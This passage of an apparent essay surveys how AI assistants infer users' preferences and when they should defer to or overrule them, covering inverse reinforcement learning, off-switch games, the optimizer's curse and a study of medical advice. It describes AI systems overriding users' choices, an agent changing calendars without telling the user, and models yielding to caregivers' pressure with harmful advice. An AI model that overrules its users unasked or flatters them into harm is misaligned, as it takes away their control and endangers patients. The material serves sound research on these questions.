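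- In the second pair, he could have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

Like many people, he preferred the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, a combination that violates his own theory. He redescribed the gambles as lottery tickets and decided that both choices depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone who trusted her second choice more could have reversed the first instead and been equally consistent.

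A second difficulty is that people disagree with themselves over time. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Because the snack was a week away, neither group was simply giving in to immediate temptation. Hungry workers can better imagine being hungry next week, while those who have just had lunch may find it easier to think about health. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling avoids this difficulty by assuming that the considered self is right.

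Experience can also change what people value, and reflection may then endorse the change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if a person has come to want something less because it is out of reach, without noticing why. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to be content with what one has. Suppose Ruth's friends moved away two years ago and she now sincerely says she prefers videos to company. She could say this even when calm and well informed. Meeting some new people might be a better test, since an adaptive preference is likely to reverse when the missing option returns.

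In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people something they could not have learned in advance and change what they care about. Brown thinks people facing such choices can reasonably consult the experience of similar people, though philosophers dispute this. Such evidence can show whether parents are usually glad they had children, but they may be glad because of values that parenthood gave them. Railton's adviser doesn't clearly solve this problem, because she might need to have lived both lives to be fully informed, and by then she might not share the actual person's values.

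The café user faces a milder version of this choice. She may come to care more about independence if she opens the café, or more about security if she stays in her job, and be glad of her decision either way. System C could truthfully predict that she would be grateful for its advice whichever option it recommended, because the advice would help determine what she came to care about.

It is therefore better to ask whether a user has a reflective preference about a particular choice than whether they have reflective preferences in general. Ruth may clearly want more sleep but have no settled view about whether half an hour of videos is worthwhile. When her judgement varies, the reason matters. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that whether it is permissible to correct a context-dependent choice depends on the source of that choice. Forgetting an early meeting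 is a different source from valuing rest differently after a hard day.

### Reflection as a standard for AI systems

AI companies have begun to use the idea of reflective endorsement in their published standards. Claude's Constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave, applies the idea to users' reliance on Claude. Users may rely on Claude for some tasks, but it matters whether they would endorse doing so "on reflection". For example, one person who asks for code may only want it to work, while another may want to learn to program. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it and also help the person find other sources of support.

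OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, addresses users' interests more through what users mean and how the assistant should treat them. The 2025 versions tell the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to help users rather than flatter them. A section added in October 2025 also tells the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Checking a conversation for such encouragement is probably easier than establishing what the user would endorse on reflection. But a rule about encouragement does little to cover a user who becomes dependent without any, whereas Anthropic's test still applies to her.

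The result of Anthropic's test depends on when the user reflects. Someone who has let an assistant write all her emails for a year may endorse the arrangement because she has lost confidence in her own writing, though she might have refused if asked at the start. Another user might have refused at the start out of pride, but now be glad of the time she saves. Applying the test requires a reason to prefer one of these moments, and the four accounts above don't all give the same one.

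Brown applies Frankfurt's distinction to recommender systems, which mainly predict how a user will respond to an item from how similar users responded to similar items. Clicks and viewing time record which desire a user acted on, but not the user's second-order desire about which one to act on. A system that learns only from clicks and viewing time will therefore serve Ruth's desire to scroll whether or not she endorses it. Brown concludes that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design.

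This is convincing for clicks and viewing time, but not for all behaviour. When Ruth sets a time limit or asks to see fewer posts of a certain kind, she is expressing a view about her own desires. A company could give such actions more weight than the hour of scrolling that follows. But many users ignore the controls they have, so a company can't assume that someone who sets no limit is happy with her feed.

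Brown would rather have recommenders ask people what they want. Platforms could run surveys, let users choose between feeds from different organisations, or let them instruct a feed in ordinary language. But he accepts that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks about it. The unhappy lawyer might start to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Similarly, if an app asked Ruth whether she would like fewer videos after eleven, the question might help to create the preference she reports. Asking whether she would like more time to unwind might produce a different one.

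## Can a system tell a user's mistake from a user's preference?

A company that worries that its questions might influence users' answers could watch what people do instead. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a person's behaviour to work out what they want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, and a program learns to act so that it scores highly. The inverse method starts with a person's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. If a driver always brakes early at junctions, for example, the program might infer that she cares a lot about avoiding collisions.

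The program also needs an *error model*, an account of how a person's choices depart from what they want. The usual one assumes that people tend to pick the better option but sometimes make random mistakes, most often when the options are close in value. The same assumption gives the formula used to turn raters' comparisons into scores for a reward model.

### An hour of news

On 27 of the last 30 evenings, Martin spent an hour reading news stories that made him angry. On the other three he read a novel. Let d be how much more he values the news than the novel. If his only mistakes are random, choosing the news 90% of the time implies that d is about 2.2, so he clearly prefers the news.

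But suppose something besides preference also draws him to the news, such as impulse or habit, and call its strength b. The formula becomes

P(Martin reads the news) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)).

| Explanation | d | b | Chance of news | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes it and chooses well | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | Leaving him alone |
| He dislikes it and is impulsive | −1 | 3.2 | 90% | Making the news harder to open |
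| He is indifferent and has a habit | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | Nothing in particular |

All three explanations predict the same record. Records from another year of evenings would give a more exact value for d + b, but would not show how much of it is d and how much is b. If the developers have assumed that b is zero, more data will only raise the probability the program assigns to Martin loving the news.

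If the company made the news app take twenty seconds to open, Martin might turn to his novel instead. That could mean he had been opening the app on impulse, or that he mildly prefers the news but doesn't think it's worth the wait. The company can tell these explanations apart only if it already knows how a delay affects impulses and preferences.

### Every preference fits every record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They imagine a program that already has a person's entire *policy*, meaning what he would do in every possible situation, so further observations and experiments would add no information about his behaviour. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is his reward function and p is a *planner* that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner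 contains all his skill and biases, so it serves as an error model. A pair fits the person if p(R) is his policy.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Martin's evenings therefore fit a desire for news, a desire for silence or any other desire. Whatever the program does for Martin, his loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits his behaviour.

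Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, come close to this minimum because each adds only a few lines of code to the policy:

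- Martin is indifferent to everything. His reward function is zero everywhere, and his planner produces his policy regardless.
- Martin is perfectly rational. His reward function gives 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to anything else, and his planner picks the highest score.
- Martin is perfectly irrational. His reward function gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to anything else, and his planner picks the lowest score.

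If Martin is perfectly rational in this sense, he wanted to miss his train every time he misread the timetable, but if he is perfectly irrational, a helpful program should stop him from doing anything he chooses.

Even if a developer finds some way to exclude these three pairs, a fourth causes trouble. Suppose the correct account is that Martin values sleep and calm, usually acts sensibly, and gives in to the news at night. Reversing both halves of the pair gives (−p, −R), in which Martin wants to be tired and upset but usually acts against those wants by looking after himself. His hour of angry reading is one of the few times he gets what he wants. The two reversals cancel out, so both pairs predict the same behaviour. They are also about equally simple, so a developer can't use simplicity to tell what Martin wants from its opposite.

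The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. They also only conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that a full account of someone's biases contains a great deal of detail. In one experiment, what people would pay for goods changed after they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences. The sign-flipped pair is a problem whether or not this conjecture is true.

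### Assumptions that data cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Two examples are "people seldom want to be miserable" and "someone who pays for a lock on an app would like to use the app less". Data on behaviour can't supply these assumptions because, without them, every possible preference fits the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

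Knowing how a person reasoned could help show what they wanted when their actions alone do not. In one example, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which aim she had. For a human player, we would first need to know what the relevant brain activity represented.

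The theorem applies to a program that assumes only that simpler explanations are better. Practical methods all assume more, so the theorem's conclusion need not hold for them, and they should be judged by whether their assumptions are acceptable.

### Trusting choices that agree

One approach is to make no claim about what Martin really wants. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) sets out in full the rule that Thoma defends, which ranks two options only when the person's choices between them never conflict. The paper separates the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how we evaluate it. Examples are the order of options on a menu, which one is the default, and when the person has to decide.

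Suppose Martin chooses the news over his novel when he decides at ten in the evening, but chooses the novel when he decides at breakfast. The rule doesn't rank one above the other. If he would never choose celebrity gossip over the novel, at breakfast or at night, the novel ranks above the gossip. A company could then safely stop offering him gossip in place of novels, but it would have no grounds for hiding the news.

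Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never declares a choice mistaken if it counts that choice, and that no other rule with this property ranks more options. Its rankings also never form cycles. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a summary of the approach, says its advantage is that it needs no "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's underlying aims.

This approach still needs someone to decide which conditions are ancillary. If the time of the decision were part of the option, "news chosen at ten" and "news chosen at breakfast" would be different things. Martin's choices would then never conflict, but they would give no guidance to anyone choosing for him. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choice as ancillary and accept the conflict. Some people would trust the breakfast choice because Martin is further from temptation. Others would trust the evening choice because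 he can only appreciate the news properly when he is about to read it. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle which one to trust.

Asking Martin which of his choices should count doesn't help either. He would have to answer before the evening, so his answer would be another choice made away from temptation, and whether to trust such choices is what we are trying to decide. Asking him which of his answers to trust raises the same problem, and this can go on forever.

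The method becomes more decisive once a company has discarded clear mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel would identify these with evidence other than the choices themselves. If someone chooses differently when part of the description is in writing, and an eye specialist finds that he is blind, we should ignore the choice he made with the written description. In earlier work on addiction, they argued for excluding choices made in the presence of cues that people associate with a drug, because these cues disrupt the way the brain forecasts rewards. A company might want to exclude choices prompted by angry headlines for the same reason, but its model of the error would be much more disputable.

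### Learning the errors from data

Developers could also try to learn a person's error model instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why this is attractive. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated how long the work would take. But a program that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

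The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, and then used the network to work backwards from behaviour to rewards. The "people" were simulated agents moving around a grid of good and bad squares. Some of them were overconfident, for example, and some saw only nearby rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, since the sign-flipped pair can also plan in the same way everywhere. So they added one of two further assumptions:

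- the person is close to making the best choices, or
- the program already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

In Martin's case, the program might have data showing that he wants to catch the 8.10 train. If he often misses it because he leaves too late, the program could learn that he underestimates how long things take and allow for this when interpreting what he does in the evening. It might then infer that he means to read for only ten minutes.

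Learning the biases could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong biases. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation would have, and the resulting errors far outweighed the gain from learning the biases, even when the program knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

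That loss is an engineering problem, and better networks may have reduced it since 2019. The assumptions are a more lasting problem. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A system that learns how Martin misjudges his walk to the station may learn nothing about why he reads the news.

A correct model of a user's errors can be very valuable, because some mistakes reveal more about her preferences than good choices do. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with two rewards in reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which reveals her preference only to an observer who already knows she is an optimist.

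### Using psychology to work backwards

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) argues that psychology should supply the error model. It compares data on behaviour to sonar. A submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to return, and can turn this into a distance only because physics explains how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. Likewise, a company needs a theory of how states of mind produce behaviour before it can infer the states of mind from the behaviour. More data alone will improve its predictions of what people do but won't show what they want.

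One proposal is to compare behaviours that are more and less automatic. Clicking on an article takes little thought, while finishing it or commenting on it usually takes more. If Martin opens many angry stories but finishes few, and finishes most of the science articles he opens, the gap suggests that his clicks overstate his interest in the angry stories.

An audit of Facebook in the United States and India gives this idea some support. Facebook's feed ranked posts from friends of a different race or religion lower, even after the researchers allowed for users' interest in the content. Users said they valued these friends' posts just as highly. The researchers didn't find the same bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. In a separate laboratory experiment, people who had to choose quickly seemed to show more bias.

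Kleinberg and Mullainathan also propose surveying a small number of users to learn how their answers relate to their clicks. The company could then apply this relationship to similar users it hasn't surveyed. Where the evidence is unclear, a system could report what they call a "psychological uncertainty interval", a range of possible motives. For Martin, this range might run from real interest to pure habit, and a cautiously designed system would not act as if either were certain.

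This method gets a good deal of information from data that companies already have, but it assumes that more deliberate behaviour is a better guide to what people want. The researchers accordingly define preferences as what people would choose "if they chose more deliberately and consciously". They add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and they cite evidence that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, so their definition won't suit every case. Infante and colleagues' doubts about treating the reflective part of the mind as the real person also apply here.

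Ranking behaviours by how deliberate they are can mislead, even when the ranking is sensible. In Epstein and colleagues' audit of X, replies were a worse guide to users' values than likes, although writing a reply takes more thought than clicking "like".

### Borrowing people's judgement

People tell mistakes from preferences every day. If Martin's sister hears him groan, "Why do I do this to myself?" as he picks up his phone, she will probably conclude that he would rather read less news, and most of his friends would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgements. But their theorem also applies to human observers, so they infer that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

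This suggests a reply to the theorem. Language models learn from text in which people describe their own and others' regrets, temptations and excuses, so they may absorb people's shared assumptions, including many that nobody could write down as rules. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the text contains people's judgements about behaviour as well as the behaviour. Many remarks like Martin's in the training text would give a model good evidence against the sign-flipped account of him.

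The reply works only if these judgements are right, or at least good enough to act on. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even one person's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. A language model may therefore learn conflicting assumptions, and which one it applies to Martin could depend on its training or on how someone words the request.

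### Inferring motives from computer use

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts this approach into practice. Its system takes screenshots as a person uses a computer, and one language model describes what the person is doing. A second model looks for descriptions that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive that would explain them. The system repeats this for each day, then combines the daily results into more general "insights" about the person. An existing system reported that one participant used a particular timer website in her work sessions. The new system concluded that she tended to turn to productivity tools only after tasks had piled up.

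The same description can support several insights. In the researchers' example, juggling administrative tasks suggests that someone takes on too much if she has also volunteered for extra duties, but that she is procrastinating if she has left more important work unfinished. This is Martin's problem again, and the language model solves it by using other behaviour as context and choosing the motive it rates as more plausible.

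Zhao and colleagues tested the insights by having nine participants record their screens for at least four days and then rate statements about themselves from −3 to 3. The 174 ratings covered both the new insights and factual statements from the existing system. The insights scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The researchers say the insights are deeper without being less accurate, because the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). But with only nine participants, the test could easily have missed a real drop in accuracy.

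Twelve other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their current tasks. When the agent used the insights, its proposals scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 when it used only information about the task. Both versions scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. One participant was writing a report and tended to browse social media when the work felt uncertain. The agent with only task information offered her an outline, while the agent with insights offered to divide the work into small tasks with planned breaks.

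These ratings are approval signals, so they are weaker evidence about people's motives than about how people react to the insights. Someone may accept a statement because it is true, or because it sounds perceptive and would fit almost anyone who works at a computer. Mixing in insights about other participants would help to tell these apart. The problem is greatest for the insights the researchers value most, those that tell people something they had not realised. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. She may be right, but she had no earlier knowledge of the motive to check the conclusion against, and an outside auditor with the same screenshots could not check it any better.

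Some errors were easier to spot. One woman disagreed with the system's inference that she browsed social media or booked personal appointments when she felt under pressure at work. Another participant had recorded her screen during spring break, so several insights described a holiday mood she didn't consider typical of herself. A third found some insights "dramatized", and the researchers acknowledge that the system tends to read too much into behaviour. They suggest that it could estimate its uncertainty or decline to interpret some behaviour, but say that nobody yet has a reliable way to make it do so.

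In the most instructive error, the system detected that a man's frequent cooking with friends competed with his research, and presented the conflict as harmful. He wondered for a moment whether he had a problem, then agreed that the two competed for his time but rejected the idea that this was bad for him. The screenshots could show how he spent his hours, but the judgement that he should spend more of them on research came from the language model.

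Zhao and colleagues see a risk of paternalism in such cases, and warn that AI systems often express subjective judgements in an authoritative tone. But they don't want systems merely to reinforce what people already do, so they think an assistant needs some view about which direction would be better for the user. As a safeguard, they propose letting users edit the agent's proposals or start with an idea of their own for the agent to refine. The man who cooked could correct the system because it had shown him its conclusion. Their agent could also change users' calendars, and if it had moved his dinners to make room for research without telling him, he might never have learned why.

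## When does overruling a user serve them better than obeying?

Few people would want an assistant to move their dinners without telling them, but most would accept some disobedience. A self-driving car should give up control if its owner thinks it is going too fast for the snow, but not if a child switches it to manual by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Should Robots be Obedient?* to argue that blind obedience is a poor long-term aim. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) collects similar cases and points out that a refusal is still disobedience from the user's point of view, even if the developers intended it.

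### What an ideal assistant gains by disobeying

Milli and colleagues set out to formalise the idea behind Teitelman's "Do What I Mean". In their model, a person and an assistant interact over many rounds. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the assistant either carries out the order or does something else. Each action has features, such as price or speed. The person knows how much each feature matters to her, but the assistant has to infer this from her orders. Her mistakes are random, as in the usual error model.

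The *autonomy advantage* is the average value to the user of what the assistant does, minus the average value to her of what she ordered. An assistant that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so an assistant can only do better by sometimes disobeying.

Suppose Leila's assistant does her grocery shopping. She normally orders a loaf that is worth 6 to her, but one week in ten she taps the wrong picture and orders one worth 4. An obedient assistant gets her an average of 5.8. An assistant that knows her tastes corrects the slip and gets her 6 every week, so its autonomy advantage over the obedient one is 0.2.

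Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal assistant serves a user at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. An ideal assistant has an accurate picture of what people might want and how they err, updates it correctly after every order, and then takes the action with the highest expected value. It can always carry out the order, so it does something else only when it expects a better result. Because its expectations are right on average, overruling the user doesn't make results worse on average.

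The ideal assistant obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, her latest order is the best choice under any preferences that fit her orders so far, so the assistant has nothing to correct. If she errs, the assistant gradually learns to recognise her mistakes, and in the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for her. People who err more often eventually benefit more, but the assistant learns more slowly from them because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

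### When the assistant's model leaves something out

The proof assumes that the assistant's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose Leila buys bread from a shop that sells loaves at £2, £3 and £5, and the assistant's model includes only price. In the model, she may prefer cheap bread or expensive bread. She usually buys the £3 loaf, which comes from her brother's bakery.

The £2 loaf is best if Leila likes low prices, and the £5 loaf is best if she likes high ones. No attitude to price makes the £3 loaf best, so the assistant will never buy it, however often she orders it. If it sends the £2 loaf, worth 4 to her, every week, its autonomy advantage is −1.8. It gains nothing in the weeks when she orders the wrong loaf by mistake, because that loaf is also worth 4 to her, and it loses 2 in each of the other weeks by replacing the right order.

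Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Assistants that lacked some of the features disobeyed too much and could do worse than plain obedience. Assistants with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than plain obedience and eventually reached the best possible result. Developers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines the same weakness without assuming that the system knows what form the person's preferences take.

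Before a company lets an assistant disobey, it can test whether the assistant's model of the user's preferences is missing features. During a *burn-in* period, the assistant carries out every order. It also considers each order by itself, works out which preferences would make that order most likely, and checks what it would have done based on those preferences. If any preferences in its model make the order the best choice, it will find such preferences and agree with the order. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something the user cares about, so it keeps obeying after the burn-in. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate of the user's preferences.

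Over a ten-week burn-in, Leila would order the £3 loaf about nine times. The model could not explain any of those orders, so her assistant would keep obeying. In the simulations, assistants whose models lacked features did better with a burn-in of ten orders, and those with complete models did no worse.

The test detects only omissions that make orders hard to explain. If her brother's loaf were the £5 one, the model would attribute her orders to a taste for expensive bread and pass the test. The assistant might then buy her the most expensive wine in the shop when she had ordered a cheap one.

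The results also depend on the user's mistakes being random. An assistant that looks for the most likely preferences acts the same way however often it assumes she makes random mistakes, which helps because nobody can infer a user's error rate from her behaviour alone. But Milli and colleagues accept that people's mistakes are not really random, and a habit such as Martin's evening news would still look like a preference. They conclude that assistants should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now developers should make sure assistants err on the side of obedience.

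### Asking before acting

An assistant can also tell the user what it plans to do and wait for her answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this option with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

The same game fits a more ordinary case. At eleven at night, Leila tells her assistant to send a furious email to her landlord. The assistant predicts that holding the email until morning might be better. Holding it is worth +2 to her if she would regret sending it (probability 0.6) and −2 if she has a good reason to send it tonight (probability 0.4). Sending it counts as 0.

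| What the assistant does | Average value to Leila |
|---|---|
| Sends the email as ordered | 0 |
| Holds it without asking | 0.4 |
| Asks, and she always knows what is best | 1.2 |
| Asks, and she is wrong with probability e | 1.2 − 2e |

Holding the email without asking is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, which is better than obeying. But if Leila never makes mistakes, asking her is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because she agrees to the delay when it would help and refuses when it would hurt. Each mistake reduces this value by 2, so asking is worth 1.2 − 2e if she errs with probability e. Overruling her is better than asking only if e is above 0.4.

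The 0.4 is also the probability that the assistant's plan is wrong. When gains and losses are the same size, overruling beats asking only if the user is more likely to be wrong than the assistant is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a user who meets this condition, a toddler in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and the child cannot judge, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

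They also prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the plan might either help or harm her. This holds even if the assistant is very confident, because she will stop the plan only if it is bad for her. If the assistant's belief about the plan's value is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the next best option is

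σ²S − |μ|C,

where S measures how strongly her chance of approving the plan rises with its true value, and C is the probability that she goes against the assistant's best guess. Asking is therefore most useful when the assistant is unsure and her answers track what is good for her.

An overconfident assistant will ask too rarely. Suppose Leila errs 20% of the time, and her assistant estimates a 90% chance that it is right about the email when the true chance is 60%. It expects a value of 1.6 from holding the email and 1.4 from asking her, so it holds the email. The true expected values are 0.4 for holding it and 0.8 for asking. Making the assistant as unsure as possible wouldn't solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an assistant with too little confidence is ineffective, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

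The game ignores the harm of interrupting Leila or overruling her. If a question lowers her payoff by 0.3, overruling her becomes better than asking once e is above 0.25. If being overruled lowers her payoff by 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Her answer at eleven at night may also only reflect her anger. If she would say "send it" whatever the facts, asking is worth no more than obeying, and holding the email is better than either.

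### When the assistant knows something the user does not

Even a perfectly rational user may lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

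| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst outcome with old code is mild. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking, even though the user never reasons badly.

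However, this gain exists only because the assistant can't tell her which code it has. If it could, she would run the code only when it suited her computer, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss. Limited communication never lowers the average result, but it can make the best possible assistant defer less often.

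This weakens system C's case for overriding the café user, since C can tell her what it has noticed about her savings. Once she knows, C needs another reason to overrule her, such as evidence that she would misjudge the risk even knowing the facts.

Some recent proposals follow this approach of informing users and then deferring to them. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes a rule that when a decision is legitimately a person's own, the model should point out risks they may not have considered and "then respect their choice". *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) holds that when a machine deliberately refuses a command, the user who gave it should have a way to override the refusal. Leila's assistant could hold the email, explain why, and send it if she insisted.

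### Overrides select for the system's own mistakes

An assistant is likely to override users mainly when it estimates an unusually large benefit, and an estimate can be unusually large because it is wrong. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked.

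Suppose an assistant considers three alternatives to a user's request. All three would serve her exactly as well as what she asked for, but the assistant's estimates of their benefit over her request have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The alternative with the highest estimate will seem better than her request by 0.85 on average. At least one alternative will seem better in seven cases out of eight, so an assistant that trusted these estimates would overrule users that often, with no benefit to them.

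The disappointment shrinks when some options really are better than others, but only slowly. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the assistant picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave the overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes to an error in their simulation.

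The effect doesn't require several alternatives. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) finds the same overvaluation whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. A system that decides case by case whether to overrule a user chooses in much the same way.

For example, suppose the true gain from an override is normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1. Overriding would then help in about 16% of cases and make things worse in the rest, as one would expect if people mostly have good reasons for their requests. The assistant's raw estimate of the gain is the true gain plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The table compares two rules for when to override.

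| | Override if the estimate is above 0 | Override if the estimate is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests overridden | 24% | 8% |
| Average gain according to the estimates | 0.83 | 1.64 |
| Average gain to the user | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| Total gain per 1,000 requests | −20 | +25 |

Under the first rule, every override looks like an improvement, but about 55% of them leave the user worse off. The second rule is the best one. By the regression formula for noisy scores, adjusted for an average gain of −1, the expected gain when the estimate is x is

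−1 + (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2,

which is positive only if x is above 1. Noisier estimates require more caution. If the noise has variance s², the threshold is also s².

Smith and Winkler recommend adjustments of this kind and call them "disciplined skepticism". But a company needs to know how much overrides help on average before it looks at any particular case. If it assumes that overrides neither help nor harm on average, the formula gives a threshold of 0. The starting figure is therefore a claim about how well users know their own needs, and a company that is proud of its product may choose one that is too favourable to overrides.

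Correcting the threshold also doesn't stop the company from overestimating its success. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the effect, stresses that in a long series of two-way choices, each choice may be sound while the estimate of their total value is too optimistic. In the table, the overrides above the threshold of 1 are worth making, but if the company judged them by its raw estimates, it would credit itself with about five times the benefit users received.

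### What deference can cost

Deference can also do harm, especially when an assistant changes good advice because the user wants to hear something else. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 medical cases based on clinical guidelines and professional reference materials, split equally among older adults, children and animals. In each case, a simulated caregiver, such as a parent or pet owner, asked an AI model playing a doctor or vet what care to provide.

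The caregiver either stated no preference or asked for a particular option that was worse for the patient. The conversations lasted up to five turns, and another AI model judged when the advice first became inappropriate. The table shows how often each model's advice became inappropriate by the fifth turn, counting only cases in which its first reply to a neutral question was appropriate.

| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver wants the worse option |
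|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The models often gave in only after the caregiver persisted. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of its first replies, and the total rose to 42% after one follow-up message. In one case, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's spit-up while stating its clinical objections. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 65% of cases when the caregiver also stressed practical difficulties. When caregivers asked for the worse option without any particular style of pressure, the judge rated potential harm as moderate or severe in 78% to 91% of each model's failures.

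These figures don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the caregivers were simulated and had instructions to keep pressing. The automatic judge's ratings may also exaggerate the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. On a matched subset, a preference for the worse option raised the failure rate by 20 and 17 percentage points in their ratings, compared with 47 in the judge's.

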